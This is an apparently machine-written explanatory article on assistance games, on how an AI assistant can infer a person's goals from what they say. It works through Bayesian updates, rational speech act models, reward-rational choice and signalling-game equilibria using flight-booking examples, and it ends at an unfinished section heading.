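# Learning a Person's Goals from What They Say: Language as Evidence in Assistance Games

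## What does it mean to learn someone's goals from what they say?

An assistance game is a mathematical model of one party helping another. Only the human knows what they want, but both the human and the AI assistant do well to the extent that the human gets it. The human is called the *principal*, the person whose goals the assistant should serve. In much of the research, the assistant learns about the goal by watching the principal act. A smaller body of work, drawing on linguistics and cognitive science as well as AI, studies how an assistant can infer the principal's goal from what they say.

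A traveller looks at three flights on a screen and tells a booking assistant, "I'd like the JetBlue flight." The example comes from *Inferring Rewards from Language in Context* by Lin, Fried and colleagues (2022), who had pairs of people play a booking game like this. An assistant, or its developer, can do at least three things with the traveller's sentence.

An assistant can treat a traveller's request for a flight as a command. It finds the flight that matches the words and books it. Next month, when the available flights are different, it knows no more about the traveller than it did before. Obedience can also fail immediately. *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (Jeon, Milli and Dragan, 2020) gives the example of a robot told "Do not go into the water", which can comply by never moving at all.

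A developer can treat the sentence as a label. The request, the three options and the flight that turned out to be right become one training example among thousands, or the traveller's thumbs-up afterwards becomes a score for the system to maximise. This produces systems that handle similar requests better, but it is risky because it takes the feedback at face value. Jeon and colleagues point to studies in which people rewarded and punished a learner according to how it did relative to their expectations, so one person could reward the same performance that another punished.

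The assistant can also treat the traveller's request for the JetBlue flight as evidence about a goal it cannot see. Given the flights on the screen, the traveller may be loyal to JetBlue, or may have wanted the only morning departure and named the airline because that was the quickest way to identify it. The assistant still books the flight, but it also updates its estimate of what the traveller cares about. It relies on that estimate when the traveller later says only "book me something to Boston".

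### The game, piece by piece

Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, gave the evidence reading a precise setting. Their name for the game, usually shortened to CIRL, is still in use alongside "assistance game". It has these components:

- $\mathcal{S}$, a set of world states: which flights are on offer, what the assistant has already booked.
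- $\mathcal{A}^H$ and $\mathcal{A}^R$, the actions open to the human and to the assistant (the R stands for "robot").
- $T(s' \mid s, a^H, a^R)$, the probability that the world moves to state $s'$ when the two players take these actions in state $s$.
- $\Theta$, a set of possible reward parameters. One member of it, $\theta$, is the true one, and it fixes what the principal wants. In the flight game $\theta$ is a list of eight weights on features such as carrier and price.
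- $R(s, a^H, a^R; \theta)$, the reward: a single number at each step, the same for both players.
- $P_0(s_0, \theta)$, the prior: how likely each starting state and each goal is before anyone has done anything.
- $\gamma$, a discount factor between 0 and 1. A reward that arrives $t$ steps from now counts $\gamma^t$ times as much as one that arrives at once.

The game begins with a draw of the human's goal, $\theta$, from a prior that both players know. Only the human sees $\theta$. At every step, both see the state, each picks an action, and each then sees what the other did. The human's policy may depend on $\theta$ and the whole history of states and actions, while the assistant's may depend only on the history. The history does not include the reward. If the assistant could observe the reward, it could often infer the goal from it and would have much less need to learn from what the human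 says or does.

Because the human and the assistant share one reward, they have no conflict of interest. This differs from the principal–agent problem in economics, where the employee has their own desires and the employer has to design incentives around them. In an assistance game, all the difficulty comes from the human knowing the reward when the assistant does not. The shared reward also gives the human a reason to teach and the assistant a reason to learn, without anyone writing either into the objective.

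The definition treats a sentence as one of the human's actions, a member of $\mathcal{A}^H$, and has no separate component for language. In the simplest case, a sentence doesn't change the state of the world and yields no reward by itself. Game theorists call such messages cheap talk, and they affect the outcome only through what the listener does next. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (2026) uses a version of the game in which the human's policy maps private information to an action, and the assistant's policy maps that action to a response. The human's action therefore functions as a message, whether or not it consists of words.

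### One update, worked through

The assistant keeps a *belief*, a probability for each possible $\theta$. When it hears an utterance $u$ in state $s$, it revises the belief by Bayes' rule:

$$P(\theta \mid u, s) = \frac{P(u \mid \theta, s)\,P(\theta)}{\sum_{\theta'} P(u \mid \theta', s)\,P(\theta')}$$

$P(\theta)$ is the assistant's belief before the utterance. $P(u \mid \theta, s)$ is the *speaker model*, the assistant's assumption about how likely a person with goal $\theta$ is to say $u$ in situation $s$. The sum in the denominator only makes the new probabilities add up to one.

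Suppose the JetBlue flight is also the cheapest on the screen, and the assistant considers two possible goals, loyalty to JetBlue and low fares, each with a starting probability of 50%. It assumes that a loyal traveller would say "the JetBlue flight" 90% of the time, and that one who wants low fares would say "the JetBlue flight" 30% of the time, since "the cheapest one" would be more natural. (The numbers are made up.) When the traveller says "I'd like the JetBlue flight", the assistant computes 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45 for loyalty and 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.15 for low fares. The probability of loyalty is now 0.45 / 0.60, or 75%.

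If the traveller had clicked on the flight without saying anything, the belief would have stayed at 50%, because both kinds of traveller want that flight and the click is equally likely under either goal. The central observation of Lin and colleagues is that how a person refers to an option carries information that the option itself does not.

Now the assistant has to book alone, choosing between an expensive JetBlue flight and a cheap Delta one. A traveller loyal to JetBlue would value them at 4 and 2, a bargain hunter at 0 and 10. If the probability of loyalty is 75%, JetBlue is worth 0.75 × 4 + 0.25 × 0 = 3 on average and Delta 0.75 × 2 + 0.25 × 10 = 4. The assistant should book Delta, even though it thinks the traveller is probably loyal to JetBlue, because booking Delta for a loyal traveller loses only 2, while booking JetBlue for a bargain hunter loses 10. If the traveller had said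 "the JetBlue flight" on two such occasions, and the assistant had treated the two remarks as independent given the goal, the probability of loyalty would be 90%. The averages would then be 3.6 and 2.8, and the assistant should book JetBlue. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove more generally that when an assistant has nothing further to learn, its best policy maximises the average reward function under its belief.

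The calculation can go wrong if the speaker model is wrong, because every number after the first depends on the assumed 90% and 30%. It can also go wrong if the list of goals is incomplete, because Bayes' rule only redistributes probability among the goals on the list. For example, a traveller who named JetBlue because of a bad experience with the other two carriers is neither loyal nor thrifty, but this assistant would classify them as loyal.

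### Inferring goals from choices

Researchers first applied the same arithmetic to behaviour without speech, where it also works. *Inverse reinforcement learning* is the problem of inferring someone's reward function from a record of their actions. It is called inverse because ordinary reinforcement learning starts with a given reward function and learns behaviour from it.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues find two flaws in inverse reinforcement learning as a way to build helpful machines. First, a robot that learns a person's reward function by watching them make coffee every morning might adopt that function as its own and try to get coffee for itself. The assistance game fixes this by giving the robot a permanent objective, to maximize the person's reward, which it learns more about over time. The second flaw is harder to remove. The method assumes that the person does the task as efficiently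 as possible, as if unobserved, but a person who wants to be understood has reason to act differently.

Behaviour may also provide too little information to identify a person's goals. *How to talk so AI will learn* (Sumers, Hawkins and colleagues, 2022) notes that several reward functions can often explain the same behaviour, as with the silent click above. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (Lazarski and Fernández Fisac, 2026) shows that, for a class of assistance games, there is a limit to what standard methods of this type can learn. When two actions serve the task equally well, an observer who assumes that the person is only doing the task learns nothing from which one the person picks.

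People are also not perfectly efficient, and an assistant that assumed they were would rule out a goal for good after one slip. The usual remedy is the *Boltzmann assumption*, under which better choices are exponentially more likely than worse ones:

$$P(c \mid \theta) = \frac{\exp(\beta\, r_\theta(c))}{\sum_{c' \in \mathcal{C}} \exp(\beta\, r_\theta(c'))}$$

Here $\mathcal{C}$ is the set of options, $r_\theta(c)$ is the reward of option $c$ to a person with goal $\theta$, and $\beta$ measures how reliably the person picks higher-reward options. With two flights whose rewards differ by 1, a person with $\beta = 1$ takes the better one 73% of the time, and a person with $\beta = 3$ takes it 95% of the time. At $\beta = 0$, choices are random and the assistant learns nothing from them. As $\beta$ grows without limit, each choice becomes a hard constraint that the chosen option was at least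 as good as every other.

When a person's choices are moderately noisy, they reveal the strength of a preference as well as its direction. If the gap in reward is 2 instead of 1, the 73% becomes 88%, so a person who cares a lot about price will pick expensive flights less often than one who cares a little. This helps explain why, in grid-navigation simulations by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, the robot learned best from a human teacher when it expected a moderate amount of noise in the human's behavior. A robot that expected perfect behavior could not distinguish between the many goals that lead to the same best path.

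Jeon and colleagues trace the Boltzmann formula to work in psychology and economics that predates its use in AI, with versions from the 1950s. They also add their own justification. If we know only that a person gets, on average, within some fixed distance of the best available reward, the Boltzmann formula is the distribution that assumes nothing else about them. This makes it a sensible default, but it doesn't show that people behave this way. Jeon and colleagues also argue that the formula applies to speech if $\mathcal{C}$ is the set of sentences the person could have uttered. Using it this way requires a speaker model, which defines the reward of each sentence.

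### What words carry, and what they leave out

People can choose only among the options at hand, but they can talk about things that aren't present. Sumers, Hawkins and colleagues use mushroom picking as their running example. A forager can warn a beginner about a poisonous species that is nowhere in sight, so the beginner need not learn about it from experience. Players' messages in the flight game show other uses of language. One player typed "anything but american", which rules out a carrier in three words, whereas a click on some other flight would not show why the player had rejected the rest. Another wrote that they would never fly Delta or American if they had a choice, and asked for JetBlue or Southwest. This gives a reason for choosing that also applies to flights neither player has seen.

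*Show or Tell?* (Sumers, Ho and Griffiths, 2020) tested how well people learn what is valuable from language compared with demonstrations. In its online game, a learner had eight seconds per round to steer a robot and collect objects, whose value depended on shape and colour in a way the learner did not know. A teacher who could see the values either sent chat messages after each round or replayed the round as a demonstration. In half of the conditions the teacher also saw the shapes and colours that the learner saw, and in the rest the teacher saw only the values. The study included 164 pairs, plus people who played alone.

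| Condition | Mean score after ten rounds |
|---|---|
| Chat, teacher shares the learner's view | 100 |
| Demonstration, teacher shares the learner's view | 98 |
| Demonstration, teacher sees values only | 105 |
| Chat, teacher sees values only | 59 |
| No teacher | 59 |
| No teacher, player sees the values | 168 |

With a shared view, learners scored about the same whether their teachers talked or demonstrated, but they learned different things. A teacher who collects a pink circle leaves it unclear whether pinkness, roundness or the combination mattered. Typing "pink circle" makes clear that the combination mattered, and only the learners in that chat condition gave it its proper weight. Without a shared view, learners taught by chat scored the same as people with no teacher. Their teachers had fallen back on remarks such as "top left corner is the best", which apply to only one round.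 A booking assistant that receives flights as rows in a database while its user looks at a web page could plausibly have a mild form of this problem.

Language may have a larger advantage when examples are few. *Characterizing tradeoffs between teaching via language and demonstrations in multi-agent systems* (2023) studied artificial agents that had to devise their own ways of teaching. It reports that agents taught by demonstration failed to learn from limited data, and that language was more robust when the teacher was not very competent.

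Even a well-placed speaker leaves things out. Many of the chat teachers who shared the learner's view named the most valuable objects immediately but took a while to mention that triangles were worthless, or never did. In the flight game, some players tried to write down their whole reward function, but Lin and colleagues found that the trade-offs between features were still ambiguous. Other messages leave it unclear how broadly they apply. Someone who asks for "the cheap jetblue flight" may like JetBlue, or may only be saying which flight they mean.

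Statements about goals can also be false. King Midas, an example Hadfield-Menell and colleagues use, sincerely asked for the wrong thing. A speaker may also knowingly say something false to get the right result today. Someone who slightly dislikes Delta can say "never Delta" to avoid this afternoon's Delta flight, but that misleads the assistant about every later one. Lin and colleagues note that a speaker who cares only about the listener's next action has no reason to be truthful about the reward.

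### Where the model came from

The idea of treating help as inference about a hidden goal predates the assistance game. In *A Decision-Theoretic Model of Assistance* (2007), Fern, Natarajan and colleagues described an assistant that watches a person pursue an unknown goal, such as cooking a particular dish or reaching a folder on a computer, and steps in to save them effort. Their 2014 journal article of the same title develops the model at length. After each action $a$ in state $s$, the assistant multiplies the probability of each goal by the probability that a person with that goal would take $a$ in $s$, then rescales the results to sum to one. For a new user, it starts with a Boltzmann model of a nearly rational person and adjusts that model as it observes them.

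This work hardly involved speech. Fern and colleagues say their framework could accommodate an assistant that asks questions, but they leave such actions out of their experiments. Fern and Tadepalli (2010) had written in *A Computational Decision Theory for Interactive Assistants* that direct communication is often difficult because of the "language mismatch" between human and computer, which was a fair reason at the time.

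The larger obstacle was mathematical. Fern and colleagues give the human a fixed policy and treat it as part of the environment, so the human may reveal a goal but never tries to. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues made the human a player whose policy is part of the solution, which meant the human could benefit from an action solely because of what the assistant would infer from it. They list communicative actions among the behaviours that optimal play produces, and in their coffee example the human explains the steps while the robot asks what the button with the steam symbol is for. In their experiments, however, a simulated human moves around a grid while the robot watches, and neither uses words. Six years later, Sumers and colleagues wrote that the field still lacked computational models of how people use language to express what they want.

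## How does a sentence become evidence about a goal?

The speaker model in the JetBlue example consisted of two made-up numbers, 90% and 30%. A real assistant would need such numbers for every sentence a traveller might say, including sentences it has never seen. It can derive them from what the words mean and the assumption that people choose their words for a reason.

The standard way to treat a sentence as evidence about a goal is the *rational speech act* (RSA) framework. *Pragmatic Language Interpretation as Probabilistic Inference* (Goodman and Frank, 2016) presents it as a mathematical version of an idea from the philosopher Paul Grice, who saw talking as a kind of rational action. On his account, listeners assume that a speaker is trying to be helpful, and use that assumption to infer what the speaker meant from what they said.

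### The three formulas

RSA builds its speaker model in layers, starting from a very simple listener. The formulas below follow *A practical introduction to the Rational Speech Act modeling framework* (Scontras, Tessler and Franke, 2021), but replace the general state of the world with the speaker's goal $\theta$. The sign $\propto$ means that the results must still be rescaled to add up to one.

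The *literal listener*, $L_0$, only rules out goals of which the sentence is false:

$$L_0(\theta \mid u) \propto \text{True}(u, \theta)\, P(\theta)$$

$\text{True}(u, \theta)$ is 1 if the utterance $u$ is true of a person with goal $\theta$, and 0 if it is false.

The *speaker*, $S_1$, imagines talking to that listener and prefers sentences that would lead the listener to the right goal:

$$S_1(u \mid \theta) \propto \exp\big(\alpha\,[\log L_0(\theta \mid u) - C(u)]\big)$$

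The term $\log L_0(\theta \mid u)$ measures informativeness. It is zero when the sentence makes the literal listener certain of the speaker's goal, and falls as the listener becomes less sure. $C(u)$ is a penalty on the sentence, for example for the effort of saying more words. $\alpha$ sets how strongly the speaker favours better sentences, much as $\beta$ does in the Boltzmann formula. This speaker never says anything false about their goal, because a false sentence would make $L_0(\theta \mid u)$ zero, and the logarithm of zero is minus infinity.

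The *pragmatic listener*, $L_1$, asks which goals would have led such a speaker to say this:

$$L_1(\theta \mid u) \propto S_1(u \mid \theta)\, P(\theta)$$

This is the same belief update as in the JetBlue example, with $S_1$ supplying the numbers.

### A worked example

Suppose a traveller has one of three equally likely goals: a cheap flight at any speed, a fast flight at any price, or a flight that is both cheap and fast. The traveller can say "cheap", "fast" or "cheap and fast". The sentences take no effort to say and $\alpha$ is 1, so the traveller chooses each sentence in proportion to the probability that the literal listener would give to the true goal after hearing it.

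"Cheap" is true of a traveller who wants only a cheap flight and of one who wants a flight that is both cheap and fast. The literal listener hears "cheap" and gives each of those goals a probability of 0.5. "Fast" works the same way, and "cheap and fast" leaves wanting both as the only possible goal.

A traveller who wants only a cheap flight can truthfully say only "cheap", and so always says it. A traveller who wants a flight that is both cheap and fast can truthfully say "cheap", "fast" or "cheap and fast". The literal listener would give the right goal a probability of 0.5 after hearing either of the first two, and 1 after hearing the third. Dividing these weights by their sum, 2, gives the probabilities that the traveller says each sentence, which are 0.25, 0.25 and 0.5.

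The pragmatic listener hears "cheap" and compares the traveller who always says it with the one who says it a quarter of the time. The equal starting probabilities cancel, so the probability of "cheap only" is 1 / (1 + 0.25) = 0.8.

| Goal | Literal listener after "cheap" | How often this traveller says "cheap" | Pragmatic listener after "cheap" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheap only | 0.5 | 1 | 0.8 |
| Fast only | 0 | 0 | 0 |
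| Both | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.2 |

A traveller who wanted both low cost and speed would probably have mentioned speed, so "cheap" is evidence that this traveller doesn't want both. A strong prior can outweigh that evidence. If the assistant starts out 80% sure that the traveller wants both and splits the other 20% evenly among the remaining goals, hearing "cheap" lowers the 80% only to 67%. This calculation keeps the literal listener's starting probabilities equal.

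### What happens when the speaker is more careful, or the long phrase is costly

The next table shows the probability of "cheap only" after the traveller says "cheap", for different values of $\alpha$. In the right-hand column, saying "cheap and fast" has a penalty of 1, and the two shorter sentences still have none.

| $\alpha$ | No costs | "Cheap and fast" costs 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
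| 1 | 0.80 | 0.73 |
| 2 | 0.86 | 0.72 |
| 4 | 0.95 | 0.70 |
| Without limit | 1 | 0.67 |

At $\alpha = 0$ the speaker picks at random among true sentences, as *Probabilistic modeling of rational communication with conditionals* (2021) points out. The pragmatic listener still reaches 0.75, because a traveller who wants both has three true sentences to choose from and says "cheap" only a third of the time. Most of the rise from 0.5 to 0.8 therefore comes from counting the true alternatives, and only the last 0.05 from the speaker trying to be informative.

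If longer phrases carry no penalty, a larger $\alpha$ makes "cheap" stronger evidence, because a more rational speaker who wanted both would almost always say so. With a penalty of 1 on the longer phrase, the effect reverses. For a traveller who wants both, the longer phrase is more informative by $\log 2$, or about 0.69, which is less than the penalty. A more rational speaker avoids it more reliably, so the listener learns less from its absence. A larger $\alpha$ therefore doesn't always mean that the assistant should read more into people's words.

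A speaker might also avoid a phrase because it comes to mind less easily, rather than because of its cost. Scontras and colleagues describe a model in which this *salience* is a fixed weight that $\alpha$ does not amplify. Suppose "cheap and fast" is half as salient as the other two sentences. At $\alpha = 1$, the pragmatic listener assigns "cheap only" a probability of 0.75, the same as if the phrase had a cost of 0.69. At $\alpha = 4$, the probability rises to 0.91 under the salience model but stays at 0.75 under the cost model. An assistant that saw only "cheap" could not tell which model was right.

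The reasoning can continue for more layers. If a speaker plans for the pragmatic listener, a new listener who reasons about that speaker would give "cheap only" a probability of 0.875. *A Rate-Distortion view of human pragmatic reasoning* (2020) studies what happens when the layers continue forever. Scontras and colleagues note that extra layers and a higher $\alpha$ can have effects too similar to tell apart from data. Most people don't seem to reason through many layers. Goodman and Frank report that in several experiments participants did no better than chance when the answer needed more layers, although one later study found deeper reasoning in about 15% of its participants.

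There is good evidence that people interpret language roughly as $L_1$ does, at least in small games. In one experiment that Goodman and Frank review, participants divided $100 in bets among a few geometric shapes that a speaker might mean. The model's predictions correlated strongly with the average bets. In other experiments, participants also took account of how expensive or slow the alternative messages were.

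But an assistant needs a model of how people speak, and most of this evidence is about how people listen. Goodman and Frank describe RSA as capturing listeners' "perhaps optimistic" assumptions about speakers. Real speakers often say more than the model expects, such as "glasses and no hat" when "glasses" should be enough. An assistant that matched human listeners perfectly could still make the same mistakes they do. Researchers have since fitted such models to what speakers say about their preferences.

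### Treating every kind of feedback as a choice

Jeon and colleagues extend the logic of RSA from speech to anything a person does that might reveal what they want from a robot. In their formalism, *reward-rational implicit choice*, the person chooses an option $c$ from a set $\mathcal{C}$, often without anyone having listed the options. A *grounding function*, $\psi$, maps each option to robot behaviour, which is either a trajectory $\xi$ (a sequence of states and actions) or a probability distribution over trajectories.

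The grounding function is necessary because the reward function scores only trajectories, so pressing a button has no reward of its own. Suppose someone switches off a moving robot when they could have left it alone. The grounding function maps pressing the switch to the robot's path so far followed by standing still, and maps leaving it alone to the path the robot was going to take. The robot can compare the two trajectories and learn that the person preferred the first. Even an untouched carpet can be evidence if people could have walked across it but took the paved path instead.

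The Boltzmann formula then gives the probability of each choice as before, with the reward of an option defined as the average reward of the behaviour it leads to:

$$r_\theta(c) = \mathbb{E}_{\xi \sim \psi(c)}[r_\theta(\xi)]$$

For language, $\mathcal{C}$ is a set of possible instructions, and $\psi$ maps each one to a trajectory picked at random from those consistent with it. This is why the robot told not to go into the water shouldn't simply stand still, because someone who wanted it to stand still could have said "don't move", which would have produced that behavior every time.

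To apply the scheme to the flight example, suppose the screen shows a cheap slow flight, an expensive fast one and a cheap fast one. A flight is worth 1 to travellers if it meets their whole goal and 0 otherwise. "Cheap" maps to an even chance of either cheap flight. That is worth 1 to a traveller who wants only a low price, and 0.5 to one who wants only speed or wants both, because only one of the two cheap flights is fast. With $\beta = 1$, the probabilities after hearing "cheap" are 0.43 for "cheap only", 0.31 for "both" and 0.26 for "fast only". With $\beta = 5$, they are 0.81, 0.12 and 0.07.

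Jeon and colleagues call this formulation equivalent to RSA. In both models, a speaker chooses among alternatives and a listener infers what led to the choice, but the speakers maximise different things. The RSA speaker above cares about the listener's belief and never says anything false, whereas the reward-rational speaker cares about which flight gets booked. This is why "fast only" keeps some probability after the reward-rational speaker says "cheap".

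### Which alternatives did the speaker consider?

Both models need a list of things the speaker could have said, and the answer can depend heavily on it. In the RSA example, with $\alpha = 1$ and no costs, the pragmatic listener who heard "cheap" gave "cheap only" a probability of 0.8. If "cheap and fast" was not an option, perhaps because the booking page has two buttons and accepts one click, the probability falls to 0.67. Adding the uninformative "I need a flight" to the original three sentences gives 0.74. Adding "cheap, and I don't care how long it takes" instead gives 0.57, because a traveller who wanted only a low price now has a clearer way to say so.

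In a laboratory game, the experimenter can fix the list of alternative utterances. But Scontras and colleagues say that RSA researchers have not settled on best practices for choosing the alternatives in ordinary speech. They suggest using linguistic theory where it makes clear predictions, and otherwise checking that the list plausibly matches what the speaker had in mind. In many applications, a program also can't sum over every possible utterance because the set is infinite, as *Communicating with Speakers and Listeners of Different Pragmatic Levels* (2024) notes. Even so, *Pragmatics in Language Grounding* (2022) lists RSA systems that handle complex sentences in instruction following, image captioning, translation and dialogue.

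*Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2021) uses the reward-rational framework to study how much harm it does to assume the wrong list of options. In one example, a shopper buys an expensive packet of peanuts because they didn't notice the cheaper one. A robot that assumes the shopper saw both concludes that the shopper likes flashy packaging and high prices.

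They then simulated people who demonstrate paths through small grids containing lava, and robots with mistaken lists of the paths those people could have shown. The results were worst when the robot's list included the best path, which the person could not show, and left out some paths the person could show. The average loss in reward was then 2.06, against 0.23 when the robot's list contained all the person's options as well as the unavailable best one. In the extreme case, the person's chosen path was the worst on the robot's list, so the robot concluded that the person wanted long walks through lava when the person wanted the opposite.

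Freedman and colleagues suggest that designers should err towards a list that is too long. This is reasonable for demonstrations in grids, but the flight example suggests caution with speech. If the traveller had only the two buttons, an assistant that adds "cheap and fast" to its list becomes overconfident, with a belief of 0.80 instead of 0.67. If the traveller was choosing among the original three sentences, an assistant that adds the long fourth one becomes underconfident, with a belief of 0.57 instead of 0.80. A longer list can raise or lower the belief, depending on which goal the extra sentence would have expressed.

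### Where do the meanings come from?

The formulas also take the meanings of sentences as given. RSA requires a specification of which goals make a sentence true, and the reward-rational scheme requires a specification of which trajectories are consistent with it. Jeon and colleagues identify the second requirement, the *language grounding problem*, as a key difficulty in learning from language. Neither model solves this problem, and later researchers have tried using a large language model to supply the missing judgements.

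A mistake about meaning can be worse than a mistake about $\alpha$. *(RSA)^2* (2025) proves that the standard pragmatic listener gives zero probability to any interpretation that the literal meaning excludes. If a traveller says "wonderful, another six-hour layover" and the assistant's table of meanings counts that as true only of people who enjoy layovers, the assistant can't detect the sarcasm by reasoning about the speaker. Further sentences from the same traveller won't help either, because Bayes' rule can't raise a goal's probability from zero.

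One repair is to make the listener unsure about the speaker as well as the goal. Goodman and Frank write this as

$$P(\theta, s \mid u) \propto P(u \mid \theta, s)\, P(s)\, P(\theta)$$

where $s$ is anything that affects how the person talks, such as the topic they have in mind or what they mean by a word. Their example is someone who complains that a kettle cost $1,000. That is an implausible price for a kettle, so the listener infers that the speaker is talking about their annoyance, and that the true price was probably lower. In *Assertion and Belief* (2026), the speaker follows a table of what the norms of a speech act allow them to say, which can override the table of what is literally true.

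The same method handles vague words. "Cheap" might mean under $100 or under $400, and the listener can infer the threshold together with the goal. A low threshold would make "cheap" very informative, but few flights would qualify. The listener weighs these two effects and can reach different thresholds for a flight to Boston and a flight to Tokyo. This only partly solves the problem, because someone must still specify the range of possible meanings in advance.

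### Does the speaker want to inform, or to get a good result?

What a listener learns from "cheap and fast" depends on the kind of speaker. Under RSA, only a traveller who wants both would say it, so the pragmatic listener is certain that the traveller wants both. With the same three flights, we can instead assume a reward-rational speaker who always chooses a sentence that gets the best result. A traveller who cares only about price then says "cheap" half the time and "cheap and fast" the other half, because the flight that is both is also cheap. A traveller who cares only about speed likewise splits evenly between "fast" and "cheap and fast". A listener who hears "cheap and fast" therefore assigns a probability of only 0.5 to the traveller wanting both, even though the speaker made no mistakes.

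Sumers, Hawkins and colleagues (2021), in *Extending rational models of communication from beliefs to actions*, compare three objectives a speaker might have. Here $A$ is the set of actions open to the listener, and $\pi_L(a \mid u, A)$ is the probability that the listener takes action $a$ after hearing $u$:

- A *belief-oriented* speaker maximises $\log P_L(\theta \mid u)$, the informativeness term from RSA.
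- An *action-oriented* speaker picks the best action $a^*$ and maximises $\log \pi_L(a^* \mid u, A)$, the log-probability that the listener takes it.
- A *combined* speaker maximises $\sum_{a \in A} \pi_L(a \mid u, A)\, r_\theta(a)$, the average reward from whatever the listener then does.

The usual laboratory games can't distinguish a speaker who wants the listener to have the right belief from one who wants the listener to pick the right object. If exactly one object is correct and the rest are worth nothing, the two goals are the same. This weakens the betting experiments as evidence about speakers' motives.

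Sumers and colleagues therefore designed a game in which every option has some value. There are nine objects, each with a shape and a colour, and the listener chooses from three of them. The speaker can send one message about what a feature is worth, and the listener takes it at face value. The message may be false. For example, if circles are worth 1, the speaker might claim they are worth 2 to steer the listener towards a circle. The table gives simulated results, first for speakers who consider only the three objects in front of the listener, then for those who consider all nine.

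| Speaker | True messages (three objects) | Reward on those three | Reward over all sets of three | True messages (nine objects) | Reward over all sets of three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Belief-oriented | 100% | 0.54 | 0.54 | 100% | 0.54 |
| Action-oriented | 33% | 1.18 | 0.49 | 44% | 0.75 |
| Combined | 36% | 1.28 | 0.52 | 53% | 0.95 |

The belief-oriented speaker is always truthful but not very useful. It rates all true messages as equally informative, so it may describe a feature that none of the three objects has. The other two speakers more than double the reward on the immediate choice, mostly by saying false things. The listener then does slightly worse on other choices than if the speaker had picked a true message at random.

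Both speakers are more truthful and much more useful when they consider all nine objects. If the combined speaker also always picks its best message, it tells only the truth and earns 1.28 over all sets of three. So a person who cares only about results can still have good practical reasons to be honest about their preferences, if they consider enough future decisions.

These are simulations in which the listener believes everything and the speaker gets one message. *Reconciling Truthfulness and Relevance as Epistemic and Decision-Theoretic Utility*, by Sumers, Ho and colleagues (2023), reports two experiments in which people played a related game. Participants cared about both truth and results, and made gradual trade-offs between them when they conflicted. A realistic speaker model therefore needs to give some weight to both.

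An assistant that doesn't know which kind of speaker it is hearing can apply Goodman and Frank's joint update, with $s$ as the speaker's objective. Suppose it thinks a traveller is equally likely to be an informing speaker or a results-directed one, and that either would always choose a best sentence by their own standard. After hearing "cheap and fast", it should give "both" a probability of 0.67, which lies between the 1 from the informing model and the 0.5 from the results-directed model. It should also think the traveller is twice as likely to be results-directed as informing, because three kinds of results-directed traveller might say "cheap and fast" and only one kind of informing traveller would.

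## How should speaker and listener behave when they want the same thing?

RSA starts with a literal listener, then defines a speaker who responds well to that listener and a pragmatic listener who responds well to that speaker. But a traveller who knows that the assistant looks beyond the literal meaning of their words may start to talk differently, and the assistant should then interpret them differently. Game theorists deal with this circularity by looking for an *equilibrium*, a pair of strategies in which neither player could do better by changing only their own.

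### Signals that start with no meaning

*Evolution of signalling systems with multiple senders and receivers* (Skyrms, 2008) analyses the equilibria of a simple communication game devised by the philosopher David Lewis. A sender learns which of several states the world is in and sends a signal, which has no meaning at the start. A receiver sees the signal but not the state, and chooses an act. Each state has exactly one right act, and both players get 1 if the receiver picks it and 0 otherwise.

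Suppose a traveller wants a cheap flight 20% of the time, a fast one 30% of the time and a direct one 50% of the time. The traveller can press one of three unmarked buttons. The assistant sees only which button the traveller pressed, then books one kind of flight. The table shows three of the equilibria.

| Equilibrium | Button for cheap, fast, direct | What the assistant books | How often it is right |
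|---|---|---|---|
| Signalling system | 1, 2, 3 | Cheap after 1, fast after 2, direct after 3 | 100% |
| Partial pooling | 1, 2, 2 | Cheap after 1, otherwise direct | 70% |
| Babbling | 1, 1, 1 | Always direct | 50% |

Lewis called an equilibrium that always gets the right result a *signalling system*. This game has six equally good signalling systems, one for each way of matching buttons to goals. Button 1 means "cheap" only because the traveller uses it and the assistant reads it that way.

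Under partial pooling, the assistant never books fast flights, so travellers who want one gain nothing by pressing a different button. The assistant has no reason to change either, because most people who press button 2 want a direct flight.

In a *babbling* equilibrium, the messages carry no information. The assistant ignores the buttons because they are uninformative, and the traveller has no reason to make them informative because the assistant ignores them. Sobel (2007), in *Signaling Games*, points out that when messages do not directly affect the players' payoffs, every game that has an equilibrium also has a babbling one. This holds even when the two players want exactly the same thing, so shared interests make good communication possible but do not guarantee it.

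Babbling is usually less stable than a signalling system, because a babbling traveller loses nothing by experimenting, while either player in a signalling system would lose by changing strategy alone. A pair may therefore drift out of babbling, although Skyrms shows that players who learn by trial and error can also get stuck.

Babbling can also be stable when signalling and listening slightly lower the players' payoffs. In one of Skyrms's examples, the rarer of two states occurs a third of the time. Signalling that state lowers the sender's payoff by 0.3, and listening lowers the receiver's by 0.1. If they communicate perfectly, each earns 0.9 on average. If neither signals or listens, each earns only 0.67, but a player who starts doing so alone earns even less. People who have given up explaining themselves to a computer would be in this position if its designers, seeing only short commands,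 had never made it interpret anything more.

### Why words are better than unmarked buttons

Lewis used games like this to explain what a convention is. In his definition, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Convention* (2007) summarises it, everyone follows the convention, expects others to follow it, and prefers that everyone follow it as long as nearly everyone does. There must also be an alternative that people would have been content to follow instead, as with driving on the left or the right. All this must be common knowledge, meaning that everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on.

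The definition doesn't require anyone to have agreed on the convention. This makes it useful for explaining language, since people without words could hardly have agreed on which ones to use. Philosophers have criticised almost every part of the definition. For example, Tyler Burge argued that people can follow a convention without knowing of any alternative. He imagined an isolated society whose members believe that theirs is the only possible language.

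If a person and an assistant follow different conventions, they can do worse than if they didn't communicate at all. Suppose the person has one of two equally likely goals and presses one of two buttons to signal it. If they share a convention, the assistant always infers the right goal. If the button presses carry no information, it is right half the time. If they follow opposite conventions, it is always wrong.

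Ordinary words reduce this danger because they already have conventional meanings. In a reference game, a speaker picks out one object for a listener. *Reasoning in Reference Games* describes these games as signalling games with conventional meanings built in.

Existing meanings can also help players escape babbling. Sobel describes an argument by the economist Joseph Farrell. Suppose an assistant always books direct flights, and a traveller says "I want a fast one". If the assistant took this literally, travellers who want a fast flight would gain by saying it and nobody else would, so the assistant can conclude that it is true. Farrell proposed rejecting any equilibrium in which some group of speakers could make such a statement. In the button game, that rules out babbling and partial pooling and leaves the signalling systems.

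### What happens when interests differ

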